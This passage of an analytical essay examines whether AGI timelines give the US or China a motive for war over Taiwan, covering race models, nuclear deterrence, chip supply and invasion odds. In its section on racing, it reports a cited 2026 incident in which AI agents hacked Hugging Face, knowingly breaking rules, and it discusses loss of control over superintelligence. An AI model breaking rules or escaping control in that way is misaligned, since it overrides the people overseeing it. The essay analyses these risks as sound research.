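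China is ahead on other measures. The Cipher Brief notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. If the ranking depends on who can use AI in factories and power data centres, China should want a decade without war.

China's military position near Taiwan is harder to interpret. The PLA is strong there, and if regional military power decides the ranking, its possible recovery from the purges is a reason for China to wait. But if compute decides the ranking, China could use that same strength to disrupt the chip supply. Its weakness in compute may give it a motive to blockade Taiwan early, although its growing military strength suggests that a later blockade would be more likely to succeed.

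| If the ranking depends on | China's position | What the model implies for China | What it implies for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Well behind | Disrupt | Keep things quiet |
| The best AI models | Slightly behind | Little reason to disrupt | Keep things quiet, with a thin lead |
| Robots and electricity | Ahead on important measures | Wait | Catch up, or disrupt |
| Military position near Taiwan | Strong and perhaps improving | Wait | Strengthen its position soon |

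Given the compute figures, the United States should favour calm over Taiwan. Each quiet year gives American companies time to build more data centres and TSMC time to move more production abroad. Washington could still arm Taiwan, because deterrence helps keep things quiet, but it would have reason to avoid symbolic gestures that anger Beijing without improving the island's defences.

American export controls on chips help preserve the US lead, but they also make China a laggard with less to lose. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. One moderator's ruling is weak evidence about Beijing, but the model also implies that a leader that tries too hard to secure first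 place can give the laggard a reason to disrupt the race.

### Opposite advice to rivals

In the model, one state has reason to wait and its rival has reason to disrupt, so the model cannot support a general claim that short timelines favour patience or that they favour war. A leader also can't secure a quiet decade alone, because the laggard has to cooperate and, according to the model, has reason not to.

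A defender of the model would reply that any theory of conflict implies different strategies for players in different positions. A chess player should trade pieces when winning and complicate the game when losing. This might even make the model useful, since it identifies which state is more likely to cause trouble.

This reply works well for predicting what states will do if they know where they stand, but they may not. If the United States and China both believed they were ahead, both would wait. If both believed they were behind, both would have reason to disrupt, even though at least one of them would be wrong. Trump says that the United States is ahead of China, while Wang warned him in a letter that the country risked falling behind. A Chinese official could reach either conclusion about China, depending on whether they looked at the figures for compute or for robots.

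### The incentive to move first

The advice that a leader should wait assumes that the laggard won't act in the meantime. In the example, the leader has an 80% chance of first place if nothing happens and 50% if the laggard disrupts the contest. Suppose the leader could prevent the disruption by acting first, for instance by putting its own forces around the chip factories, but doing so would lower its expected value from 0.8 to 0.7. Ignoring the possibility that a disruption fades before AGI arrives, the leader should act first if it thinks the chance of disruption is greater than one in three. The laggard can do the same calculation, and if it expects the leader to act soon, it has to move sooner or lose its chance.

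*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) describes similar reasoning about AI programmes. Once a state thinks it could reach AGI with a large enough effort, it may conclude that its rival could too. It would then start sprinting immediately, even if unsure whether the science was ready. The paper warns that this could break an arrangement that had kept states from racing for years but depended on AGI seeming out of reach.

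A defender could answer that moving first helps only if the move is quick and its results last. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* argues that to dominate, an actor has to reach *escape velocity*, the point at which its power sustains itself, before others can recognise the threat, coordinate and push back. According to the essay, this is much less likely if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years. Retaliation would also shorten the time that a state's gains last. If it cut the average from five years to one, the chance that a gain still counted would fall from 63% to 25% with an average wait of 3 years, and from 29% to 8% with an average wait of 12.

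This is a good answer for slow moves, such as building chip factories or stockpiling weapons, which rivals can see and match. It is less convincing for a blockade, which China could begin within days. But the United States and its allies could respond for as long as the blockade lasted, so to see a blockade as worthwhile, a Chinese government would have to believe that AGI was close or that the response would be weak.

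### What counts as a chair

Players in musical chairs can see what they are competing for, but it is less clear what leading in AI means. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities count, by what margin and for how long. He also asks why an argument that treats AI models as decisive leaves out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. These omissions matter for Taiwan because an attack might reduce American compute, but it would also damage China's trade and probably push other Asian countries closer to the United States.

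Many things could count as a chair. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), suggests that the contest may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI approaches.

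Smaller states may have to secure a chair in a different way from the superpowers. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives them little chance of competing and describes a strategy it calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that it wins. Even if the superpower did win, its ally would have no protection against it. The oiip paper treats the contest between the United States and China as "first-past-the-post" but argues that other countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building the best models themselves, which would leave chairs for most players.

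A defender could say that a planner doesn't need a complete list of chairs. Chips, electricity, engineers and reliable allies would help a state under almost any account of how AGI leads to power, so it should collect those. I think this is sensible advice, but it weakens the case for acting early, because states mostly acquire these things by building and bargaining. A war over Taiwan might keep chips from a rival, but it would be a poor way to get them, since the factories might not survive the fighting.

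The most serious of the model's three internal problems seems to be that the chairs are undefined. Until someone defines them, nobody can tell which state is ahead, and the model's advice depends on that. The other two problems, conflicting advice and the incentive to move first, occur in many real conflicts, so a model that reproduces them may be accurate.

### Premises that need outside evidence

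None of the five premises follows from the formulas. Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, so the claim that the date is uncertain needs little proof, but the arrival rate needs a good deal of it. If the rate is constant, an even chance of AGI by the end of 2031 implies an average wait of about seven years from the end of 2026. A five-year gain would then have a 41% chance of counting, compared with 14% for someone who expects to wait 30 years.

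Whether AGI would fix the ranking is a technological and military question. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that losing the race would be far less frightening if AI gave no decisive strategic advantage, because the winner could not dominate all the other nations combined and they might catch up in time. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions Washington's belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, and The Cipher Brief denies that any single threshold confers one. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of a race what they would do after winning if China caught up a year or two later. Unless they have an answer, winning brings only a year or two of advantage, which is little to gain from a war.

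The premise that one side's gain is the other's loss also needs evidence, because both sides could lose. Rendall and colleagues argue that at most one party could win a race to AGI, and that humanity could lose control of AI. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 58%, of several powers surviving at 25%, and of one nation dominating at 17%. These are one person's guesses, and a commenter objected that the essay too readily assumed AGI would give any nation a decisive advantage before it became a danger to everyone.

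Even so, the model leaves out the risk that an attempt at domination ends in catastrophe. By the essay's guesses, such an attempt avoids catastrophe only one time in four. If a gain made for that purpose has a 63% chance of lasting until AGI arrives, and the two chances are independent, there is about a 16% chance that the gain lasts and the attempt avoids catastrophe.

Evidence about chips, armies and the speed of AI progress is needed to determine whether a state's position just before AGI arrives would decide the ranking. The model also assumes that states cannot change when AGI arrives. This assumption most urgently needs testing in the case of Taiwan, because a war there would interrupt chip production and probably delay AGI. Suppose that a blockade doubled the average wait from 12 years to 24. The chance that a five-year gain would count would fall from 29% to 17%, and the chance of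 war before AGI, at 2% a year, would rise from 19% to 32%. A laggard that was catching up might accept this in return for more time, but if it was falling further behind, the delay would only postpone its defeat.

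## Whether AGI would fix the ranking of states

AGI would fix the ranking of states only if the first state to reach it gained enough power to dominate the others and used that power before they caught up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes that use of power as a possible "phase change", after which the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely.

### From automated research to military dominance

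Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that AI will take over AI research and soon reach superintelligence. The leading state would then have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, and by using them to develop weapons it would make a century of military progress in less than ten years. Robots would take over physical work too, so the economy would grow by tens of percent a year and factories would build drones by the billion. Within a few years, the leader could destroy any rival's military power without heavy losses, even if the rival had nuclear weapons.

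Aschenbrenner's model for this is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's army was the fourth-largest in the world, held prepared defences, and had at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better night sights, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

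The comparison gives a rough estimate of how long a lead in AI would have to be to be decisive. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, progress would run at ten times its normal speed, and a lead of two to three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the gap in the Gulf War. At that speed, a lead of seven months would be worth only about six years. For seven months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run at about 34 times its normal speed. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive, but only in a rapid *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI so fast that the leader has superintelligence while its rival still has roughly human-level systems.

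Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

However, faster invention takes time to produce a stronger army. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and then an armed force that knows how to use it. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and hold information that nobody else has. A state that had just reached AGI would still have to build its weapons and train its crews, as the coalition in 1991 had already done.

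### The limits of intelligence in war

Even a state that had done both might not win easily. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues that war limits what even a perfect intelligence can achieve, because the enemy adapts. Armies avoid being predictable, so no plan works against everything they might do. Germany conquered France in 1940 by outwitting its enemies, but French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have identified the best plan available to Germany, but that plan could still have failed.

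Weisiger thinks speed has limits too. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AGI would keep losing equipment. It could fight only as fast as its factories could replace what it lost. A military victory might also fail to produce the political result the winner wanted, as happened to the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq even though it had enough firepower.

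Aschenbrenner has a good reply on counter-innovation. The two sides in Ukraine invent at roughly similar speeds, but if one side invented ten times faster, the other would always be preparing for weapons that its enemy had already replaced. His robot factories would also ease resupply, but only once they were built. Weisiger's objections therefore apply best to the first year or two after AGI, and to a war between two advanced militaries. If rivals caught up within that period, the leader might never reach the point where Aschenbrenner's argument becomes strong.

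Weisiger adds that advanced AI would make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. This could make Taiwan harder to invade, no matter which state led in AI, as long as the island had the technology and enough supplies.

### What it would take to end nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are a more basic obstacle to dominance, because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with the United States or China but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He concludes that no amount of economic growth from AGI would allow a state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, agree that a state could gain unrivalled power to coerce others if AI undermined deterrence, but they consider it an open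 question whether AI will do so.

To end deterrence, a state would need either a nearly perfect missile defence or a *disarming strike*, an attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. A disarming strike would be difficult because the attacker would have to find every submarine at sea and destroy them all at about the same time. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to make this possible, but Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that physics limits how much useful information, such as engine noise, can travel through seawater. The attacker would also have to hit mobile missile launchers before they move, along with bombers that the enemy may have hidden or kept in the air.

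Warning systems are also a problem for the attacker, since a state that detects an attack can launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike* suggests that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Cyberattacks could slow them further. Fearon replies that disabling a command network works only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Missile defences would then have to stop any that survived.

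All of this would have to work the first time. Suppose that an attacker had a 95% chance of dealing with each of four targets, namely submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and warning systems, and that these chances were independent. Its chance of complete success would be only 81%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for how large a prize would justify such a risk. If π is the chance of success, D is the damage from retaliation and fixed costs are zero, the prize must be worth more than

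D(1 − π)/π.

At 81%, the prize would have to be worth nearly a quarter of the damage from a nuclear war. If each chance rose to 99%, it would have to be worth only about 4%. But Fearon doubts that an attacker could ever know these chances, because it could not rehearse the strike against real submarines and launchers. He cites the nuclear strategist Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much sensor data may be impossible for any computer, and that decoys can make this even harder.

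The defender would also respond as the danger grew. Fearon suggests that it could isolate its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, or hide weapons on the seabed or even inside the enemy's country. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that such changes may come too late. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s, so submarines ordered today might face weapons that their designers did not anticipate.

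Other responses are much quicker but more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib mention letting more officers order a launch, and using "dead hand" systems that would fire automatically unless someone kept cancelling the launch. *Against racing to AGI* adds that states afraid of losing their weapons would have to treat increasingly ambiguous signs of attack as real. China's deterrent would therefore more likely survive an American lead but become more prone to accidents. China has more reason to worry than the United States because its arsenal is smaller.

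Even a secure nuclear deterrent might not protect China's position on Taiwan. Goldstein and Salib expect nuclear powers to keep avoiding nuclear threats in conflicts that do not endanger their survival, so a state with AGI could win such conflicts with better conventional weapons. But Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more may prevail. Taiwan is one of his examples, and on his account China might be able to hold its position there despite being behind in AI.

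The motive for preventive war therefore depends on what Chinese leaders care about most. If they mainly feared for the survival of Communist Party rule, they would have little reason to attack, because they could expect nuclear weapons to protect it. They would be less sure that nuclear weapons could keep unification possible, if that was their main concern.

### How long leads last

Leads in AI have been short so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of capability. American developers have built every leading model on that index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months, in data up to December 2025. The Stanford AI Index reports a 2.7% gap, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) described in April as near parity. The two findings are compatible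 because a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

The gap between closed models and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, is also short. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and have reached the same scores an average of four months later. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If open-weight models improved at that pace, they would need about seven months to reach the level closed models have now. A rival can therefore expect to have something close to today's best AI within a year, without spying.

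Aschenbrenner could accept these figures and still expect dominance. A seven-month lag makes a small difference in capability during ordinary progress, but could make a very large one during an intelligence explosion. However, he also thinks China could shorten the lag by stealing the key algorithms or a trained model, and then start its own intelligence explosion. He believes China could make adequate chips, and that it could build power plants faster than the United States. His prediction of lasting American dominance therefore depends on American laboratories greatly improving their security, which he says is now so poor that stealing from them is trivial.

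The leader would also have to decide how to use its lead. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers what the United States might do with a one-year lead over China. It could sabotage Chinese AI programmes by hacking, seek approval for airstrikes on the Chinese mainland, share its AGI with Beijing, or just enjoy a year of rapid growth. Sabotage and airstrikes could start a war with a nuclear power, sharing would give up the lead, and pursuing growth alone would let it run out. Gwern recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear attack on Moscow while the United States was still ahead. An attack might have preserved the American monopoly, but the government was never going to launch one.

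Aschenbrenner proposes that the country leading in AI impose safety rules on other countries and offer them peaceful uses of AI in return, as the United States did with nuclear technology. But the nuclear rules left the Soviet Union and China with their weapons. A similar arrangement for AI might keep AGI from smaller states without preventing China from catching up. Chinese leaders therefore have to judge whether a future American government could and would use a brief advantage against them.

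Early economic leads might grow even if nobody used force. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they own. A lead in any of these can fade as the follower copies the leader and invests. But wider use also produces data that improve the AI, which encourages people to use it more, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Let a and b be the yearly rates at which leads in technology and use would fade by themselves. Let β be the strength with which wider use improves technology, and ρ the strength with which better technology widens use. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

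βρ > ab.

If both leads would fade at 20% a year, ab is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are both above 0.2. The lead can also grow because better AI directly speeds up AI research. The technological lead then reinforces itself, and the economies diverge even if β and ρ are low.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. The economies converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted. Even with a three-month head start, it was 39% to 46%.

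These shares depend on Sytsma's assumptions. For each run, he drew the rate at which a technological lead grows or fades by itself from a uniform distribution between −0.30 and 0.50, so the lead reinforced itself from the outset in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs, which represent self-improving AI, produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Such a gap appeared in about 78% of them and only 5% to 6% of the others. A government therefore cannot use the simulations to estimate how likely dominance is, but they do suggest that extreme dominance depends mainly on whether AI accelerates its own improvement and whether the leader can keep the benefit.

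Sytsma also tested what the follower could do after the leader's income reached five times its own. If the AI was self-improving, even a strong campaign to restrict the leader's chips and hardware prevented a hundredfold income gap in only 12% of cases. Without self-improvement, a moderate campaign prevented it in more than half. A follower that expected self-improving AI would therefore have reason to act before the gap became obvious. But a hundredfold gap would not by itself defeat a nuclear-armed state, as North Korea shows. Sytsma also assumes that people can deploy AGI reliably and keep control of it.

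### If no state controls the result

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument the two assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

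The first danger is war. If Chinese leaders believed that American superintelligence would end their nuclear deterrent, they would see the project as a threat to China's survival. They might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk, and they find a problem with each. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. China might expect to win, but a race close enough for that would leave no time for safety. Chinese spying could also let China keep up by stealing American research, but preventing it would give China more reason to attack.

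This argument shows that China would have a motive for war, but not that war would follow. The American deterrent would still work before superintelligence existed, so before attacking, China would have to believe that its attack would succeed and that the United States would limit its response. Rendall and colleagues doubt that officials would go to war against a nuclear power over a technology that many regard as science fiction, although they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. China would also have to expect a very bad outcome from losing the race to superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. A Chinese leader who trusted Fearon's account of nuclear weapons would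 not expect either outcome.

Katzke and Futerman's claim about American motives is also too strong. The United States might race even if China was unaware of the stakes because it feared that China would understand them later.

The second danger is losing control of the AI, since a system able to defeat every military could also defeat the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, since rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. Rapid progress would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a race would encourage developers to spend less on them.

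This part of the argument is more convincing, but it shows only that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage than if it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman say that they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they later call the probability high, which does not follow from their argument. The evidence is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly. But they also quote a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

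The winning country's public might not stay in control either. The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could use it to take over their own state. An American victory might then not preserve the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. But the result depends on the low value they give to racing alone. If a state valued sole possession of a controlled superintelligence at 20 and an uncontrolled one at 0, it would prefer mutual restraint only if the chance of losing control exceeded 50%.

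They also give an example in which a state would still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction, they will accept the smaller risk and build it.

The effect on the value of being first is easy to calculate. Let m be the chance that AGI escapes control, whichever state builds it. Suppose that coming first is worth 1 if control holds, coming second is worth 0, and loss of control costs both states x. Coming first is then worth (1 − m) − mx on average, and coming second is worth −mx. The difference is

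1 − m.

The value of being first therefore falls in proportion to the chance of losing control. The size of the resulting catastrophe does not affect this value, because both states suffer it whichever one causes it.

In the musical-chairs example with an average wait of three years, a laggard gained 0.19 by disrupting the leader's AI programme. That gain falls to 0.14 if m is 25% and to 0.09 if m is 50%, but the losses from a war do not fall with it. A laggard that expected to lose 0.12 from the disruption should therefore go ahead if m is zero but hold back if m is above about 36%. However, a high m could give the laggard a different reason to attack if it wanted to stop anyone from building AGI.

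The simple result changes if governments think that one side is more careful than the other. If a government puts the chance of losing control at m₁ for its own AGI and m₂ for its rival's, being first is worth

(1 − m₁) + (m₂ − m₁)x

more than being second. With m₁ at 10%, m₂ at 20% and x at 10, this is 1.9, compared with 0.9 if both chances were 10%. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's therefore has a stronger reason to be first, and the worse it thinks the catastrophe would be, the stronger that reason becomes. Leaders in Washington and Beijing could both think this way, and by racing they would make loss of control more likely for both.

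## What acting early would gain: war over Taiwan and strikes on AI facilities

In the musical-chairs example, a laggard could make the contest even for about five years by cutting off the leader's chips. China could try this against the United States by attacking Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, or the American data centres that use them. A Chinese government that took AGI seriously would want to know which country would lead in AI after such an attack, and how long the attack would delay AGI.

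### Who could replace Taiwan's chips

TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to the German broadcaster DW. *October report 20251001* (2025) puts TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, which includes much simpler chips, at 70.2% in the second quarter of 2025.

The main American alternative is in Arizona, where TSMC is investing $165 billion. Its first plant there already makes the type of chip that Nvidia uses. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick explain that TSMC has had to send those chips back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Until TSMC can do this work in Arizona, a war over Taiwan would also delay American-made chips. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects most advanced chips to keep coming from Taiwan for the foreseeable future.

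Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund estimated that all of TSMC's foreign plants, running at full capacity, would supply less than 10% of its output, according to TweakTown's *Taiwan is king*. The Arizona plan was then worth about $65 billion, so her figure may now be too low. Even so, the balance is shifting slowly. The research firm IDC forecasts that contract chipmaking capacity will grow by 8.4% a year in the United States and 2.8% in Taiwan between 2025 and 2029, according to SemiMedia. If American capacity started at a tenth of Taiwan's, it would reach only about an eighth by 2029.

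The main obstacle to moving chip production out of Taiwan is that suppliers and experienced engineers work close to the plants there. Cost is a smaller obstacle. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* calculates that TSMC pays less than 10% more to process a silicon wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan, because machines account for most of the expense and labour for less than 2%. Haver Analytics notes that TSMC has committed to five more Arizona factories but keeps its most advanced research and trial production in Taiwan. One Taiwanese research firm expects TSMC to keep its lead until at least 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*.

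China has its own chip factories, but their chips are slower and less efficient. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that Chinese companies struggle to make them in large numbers because export controls deny them the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In 2024 the head of Huawei's cloud business acknowledged that China had limited computing power. But a war might harm China's production less than Taiwan's. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States would find it hard to stop Chinese factories without bombing them, and might not try if the war wasn't mainly about AI.

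The same essay cites two estimates of how long the world would take to recover from the loss of Taiwan's factories. In one, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years, which is nine times as long. The estimates measure different things, but both bear on how long an attack would hold back AI.

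Estimates of the economic loss are no firmer. Meishi Journal (2026) puts the worldwide economic risk at $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of annual world output, but cites no source. As a leading exporter, China would bear a large part of any such loss, and this would weaken its motive for a preventive war.

### A worked example

Both countries would lose imported chips in a war, so the effect on their relative strength depends on what each already has and what it can make at home. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 20. In peacetime the United States adds 100 units a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, and China adds 20, 10 of them from Taiwan. Each country can therefore make 10 units a year at home. These numbers are invented, but the small share that the United States makes at home fits Glaser's estimate.

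*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation, uses a similar method. It takes its starting figures from AI 2027, a scenario about a race between a fictional American company and a Chinese one. The American company begins with about nine times as much compute as the Chinese one, and an invasion cuts the supply of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18.

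In the table, "settlement" means a deal under which China gets 30 of the 100 units Taiwan makes each year, up from 10. The last column assumes a country needs 400 units to build AGI.

| What happens | US compute as a multiple of China's after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years until either country has 400 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3 |
| One-year blockade | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
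| Settlement | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Taiwan's factories lost, each country makes 10 a year | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 30 |
| Factories lost, China raises its output to 20 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 19 |
| Factories lost, the US raises its output to 20 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 15 |

Destroying the factories narrows the American lead in every case, but it does not put China ahead quickly. The United States would keep the chips it already had, and China would also lose its chip imports. Even if China made twice as many chips as the United States after the war, it would need eight years to catch up.

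The existing stock would matter less if chips aged quickly. If every chip became useless after five years, only domestic production would count from then on. The two countries would have equal compute if each made 10 units a year, and China would have twice as much if it made 20 while the United States made 10. A war would therefore leave the United States ahead at first, but which country led later would depend on how fast each expanded its own factories.

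Losing Taiwan's factories would affect the date of AGI more than the ranking. The long waits in the last column apply only if nobody replaces the lost production. If other companies could replace it after 20 months, the United States would reach 400 units 1.5 years late. If replacement took 15 years, the delay would be 13.5 years.

A shortage of chips would delay AI progress less if researchers kept improving algorithms during the war. AI 2027, quoted in the simulation, estimates that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms. However, researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

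### Invasion, blockade and settlement

An invasion would probably lead to one of the last three rows of the table. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that one side would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry in a shooting war. China might still capture some of TSMC's technology, but much of the company's advantage lies in what its engineers know, and according to the essay, few of them would be likely to cooperate with an occupier. The United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and act against smuggling, so even if China won, it could have fewer chips than before.

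*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a better result for Beijing, in which Taiwan falls, economic warfare ends the American boom in AI investment, and China's AI industry becomes the world's best by 2030 or earlier. A commenter replied that a war would also stop trade between China and the United States, causing a crisis that could hold back AI in both countries. This seems right for a long war, in which American companies might find it harder to borrow money for data centres, but Chinese companies would lose export income.

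A blockade might leave the factories standing, so China could reverse it. That makes it less harmful than an invasion but limits what it can achieve. In the example, a one-year blockade cuts the American lead from 5 to 3.7, but the lead recovers to 4.6 four years after shipments resume. To gain much from a blockade, China would have to maintain it until AGI was close, or use it to obtain something more lasting.

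China's demands could include chips. The essay suggests that the United States might end a blockade by relaxing export controls or giving China access to technology from TSMC or ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. American leaders who did not take AGI seriously might think they were giving up little, and might even welcome a larger market for American companies.

The settlement could be China's best result. In the example, it leaves the American lead at 2.3 after five years, almost as small as if China had destroyed the factories and each country made 10 units a year. AGI arrives only about nine months late, and China keeps its trade. A government that mainly wanted to narrow the compute gap would therefore have reason to threaten Taiwan's factories but little reason to destroy them, though a government that wanted more time would prefer to destroy them.

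A settlement that gave China chips would also avoid part of the commitment problem, because the United States could restore its export controls later but could not easily recover the chips already delivered. For that reason, Washington might refuse such a deal if it took AGI seriously. It has not offered China chips in exchange for calm over Taiwan, but President Trump has been willing to bargain over arms sales to Taipei. American allies fear that he will trade those sales for Chinese concessions, according to Francis (2026), in *Trump-Xi Meeting Prediction Market Odds At 2%*.

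### A war for other reasons

China could attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, a possibility these calculations leave out. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that Xi may want unification in his lifetime, and that Chinese leaders may expect slower growth and an ageing population to weaken the country later. The essay criticises most AI forecasts for mentioning a Taiwan war only as a response to AI. In one scenario, China blockades Taiwan in 2034, and only because the United States has launched cyberattacks on its AI programme.

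The essay acknowledges that this argument is stronger for someone who expects AGI in the 2030s than for someone who expects it sooner. American officials' recent reasons for expecting no invasion before 2028 fit the argument, because none concerns AI. The reasons include the purges and Taiwan's own election. The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say* reported that three of the people who spoke to Reuters thought Beijing might also wait for the 2028 American presidential election.

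Newer odds of an invasion are lower than the essay's, which were 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. In mid-June 2026, the price on Polymarket, where traders bet on events, implied a 15.5% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). By late July the implied chance had fallen to 13%, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32% in May.

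The risk per year had hardly changed by the summer of 2026, because the lower odds also cover a shorter period. A 13% chance over 17 months is a risk of about 10% a year, and Manifold's 32% implies about 11% a year, the same as the older odds did. The American assessment in October may since have lowered the risk. Orrery also warns that few people were trading on the Polymarket question, so small movements in the price mean little.

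In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that China would launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by 2028 (casens, 2022, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*). On a related question, 86 forecasters gave higher odds for a full-scale blockade, with a 40% chance before 2030 and 70% before 2035. The blockade figures imply a risk of 12 or 13% a year. At that rate, the chance of a blockade before AGI is about 27% if the average wait for AGI is 3 years and about 60% if it is 12.

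Experts' warnings about Taiwan have a poor record, which is a reason to treat all these odds with caution. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists several warnings whose dates have passed without an invasion. Robert O'Brien, a former American national security adviser, said in 2021 that an invasion could come within two years, and he said the same in 2023. People who make such predictions may hope that their warnings will help prevent a war.

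If a war might start anyway, expectations about AGI could affect when it starts and what is attacked more than whether it happens. In the essay's most worrying case, leaders begin to take AGI seriously during a war that started for other reasons. They would then be more likely to attack chip factories and data centres, and much less likely to cooperate on safety.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

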